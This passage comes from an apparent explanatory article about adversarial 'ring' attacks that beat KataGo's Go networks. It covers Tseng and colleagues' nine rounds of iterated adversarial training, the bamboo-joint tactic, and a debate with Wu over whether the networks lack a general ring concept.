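Every victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably in part because its training data still included games from those rounds. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, and they remained vulnerable when they searched very little.

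These defences didn't reliably work against new attacks. The final adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. No victim had trained against this adversary, so its win rate measures how well the ninth victim handles an unfamiliar ring. The adversary also beat every earlier victim at 4,096 visits, which suggests that it exploits an old weakness that remained after eight rounds of other attacks.

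As a further check, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that never played the intermediate victims. They started from an early version of the original adversary that didn't yet attack rings. The new adversary still learned a ring attack, and it won 81% of its games against the ninth victim at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*.

This attack uses the bamboo joint, a shape that normally connects stones securely.

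```
 X X
 . .
 X X
```

If White plays on one of the two empty points, Black connects the stones by playing on the other. The adversary lets the victim build a large ring held together by such joints and surrounds it, leaving many of its own stones in atari. It then threatens to cut one joint. The victim could save itself by capturing some of the stones in atari, but it connects the joint instead. That leaves the whole ring in atari, and the adversary captures it on the next move.

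The defence also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original June 2022 network beat the ninth victim in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo. The nine rounds of retraining added only 256 million training steps to the network's original 11.8 billion, or about 2%, so much longer training might have produced a more general defence.

### A missing feature or many kinds of fight

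Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go networks fail to represent ring shapes as a feature, although amateurs easily learn to recognise them. They argue this mainly because the attacks hardly differ for a person. They illustrate ring attacks by adversaries trained against KataGo's own networks, the ninth victim, and the transformer, and in all of these a player can simply capture the inner group before losing the ring. Someone who can beat one attack can almost certainly beat the others, whereas the victims had to learn them one at a time.

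Wu disputed how much can be concluded from the new variants. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, he argued that ring fights come in a huge number of tactical kinds. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. It may be solid or loosely connected, and the inner group may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring's owner may be in a liberty race against an outside group, trying to make eyes for the ring, or both. Some liberties may depend on a ko or require a preparatory move before the opponent can fill them. There can also be a ring inside the ring. Two or three possibilities for each feature give hundreds of combinations, before counting differences in the size of the ring or the number of liberties each group has.

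Once an adversary finds one combination that works, its training does little to push it to find others. Wu therefore expects each new adversary to end up exploiting a more or less arbitrary weakness, and a new successful attack doesn't show that the network has learned nothing general from the earlier ones.

Wu agrees that what networks learn from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over well enough to rings. The two sides differ mainly on whether the later attacks show that the network lacks a general feature or that it hasn't yet seen enough kinds of ring.

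The evidence doesn't establish the literal claim that the network has no representation of rings. KataGo's judgement changes sharply when one stone closes a ring, so something inside the network responds to the closed shape. The attacks show that the network doesn't use this information correctly. Tseng and colleagues measured wins and losses and didn't look for a general ring feature in the victims' activations, so the attacks can't show whether one exists.

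The nine rounds make it unlikely that the network only needed to see rings more often. It played 18% of its games against a ring-building adversary, more than 200 times KataGo's initial 0.08%, which should have been enough if rarity were the only problem. But each adversary mostly repeated one style, so the victims saw few kinds of rings, and more variety might have helped.

A better test would directly control the variety of rings in training. A researcher could sort rings into four kinds by two properties, such as whether the ring has an eye and whether the fight includes a ko, and train KataGo on all but the rings with both. Before and after training, the researcher would measure the network's error without search on pairs of closed and broken rings of all four kinds. If the network learns something general about rings, the extra error on closed rings should also shrink for the missing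 kind, but if it learns case by case, that error should remain until training includes the missing kind. Repeating the experiment with different kinds left out would guard against one that happens to be unusually hard.

The number of retraining rounds also matters. A post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* describes two possibilities. The weaknesses may resemble those of image classifiers, where slightly different noise defeats each new defence, or a network may be able to learn one concept after another until no obvious weakness remains. In the second case, successful attacks should eventually become harder to find or work only against shallow searches.

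The nine rounds are inconclusive on this, because the computation needed to find an attack went up and down. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the final adversary beat the same victims, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the weaker adversaries got stuck on poor versions of the attack. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A way to generate varied attacks with less computation would make many more rounds practical.

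### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published tests of a trained adversary against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. Tseng and colleagues chose the May 2024 network partly because it had the same 18-block design as the one they had already attacked. KataGo released its first 28-block network that month, but they would have had to change their software to test it. KataGo moved its self-play to a large 40-block network in April 2026, before the switch to transformers. The updates on KataGo's training site include no results on rings for the 28-block or 40-block networks, and no information on whether self-play still starts from ring positions.

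Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest engines by playing in a deliberately foolish and chaotic way, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网科技, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). The play he describes resembles Pelrine's earlier wins. But the article names no current network and includes no new games, so it isn't evidence about the 2026 versions.

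The earlier results suggest that current networks would probably beat the old adversaries, at least if KataGo has kept the ring positions in its training. Two more years of training may have covered many more kinds of ring, so the 56% from 2024 is not a reliable estimate of how well a new adversary trained against a current network would do.
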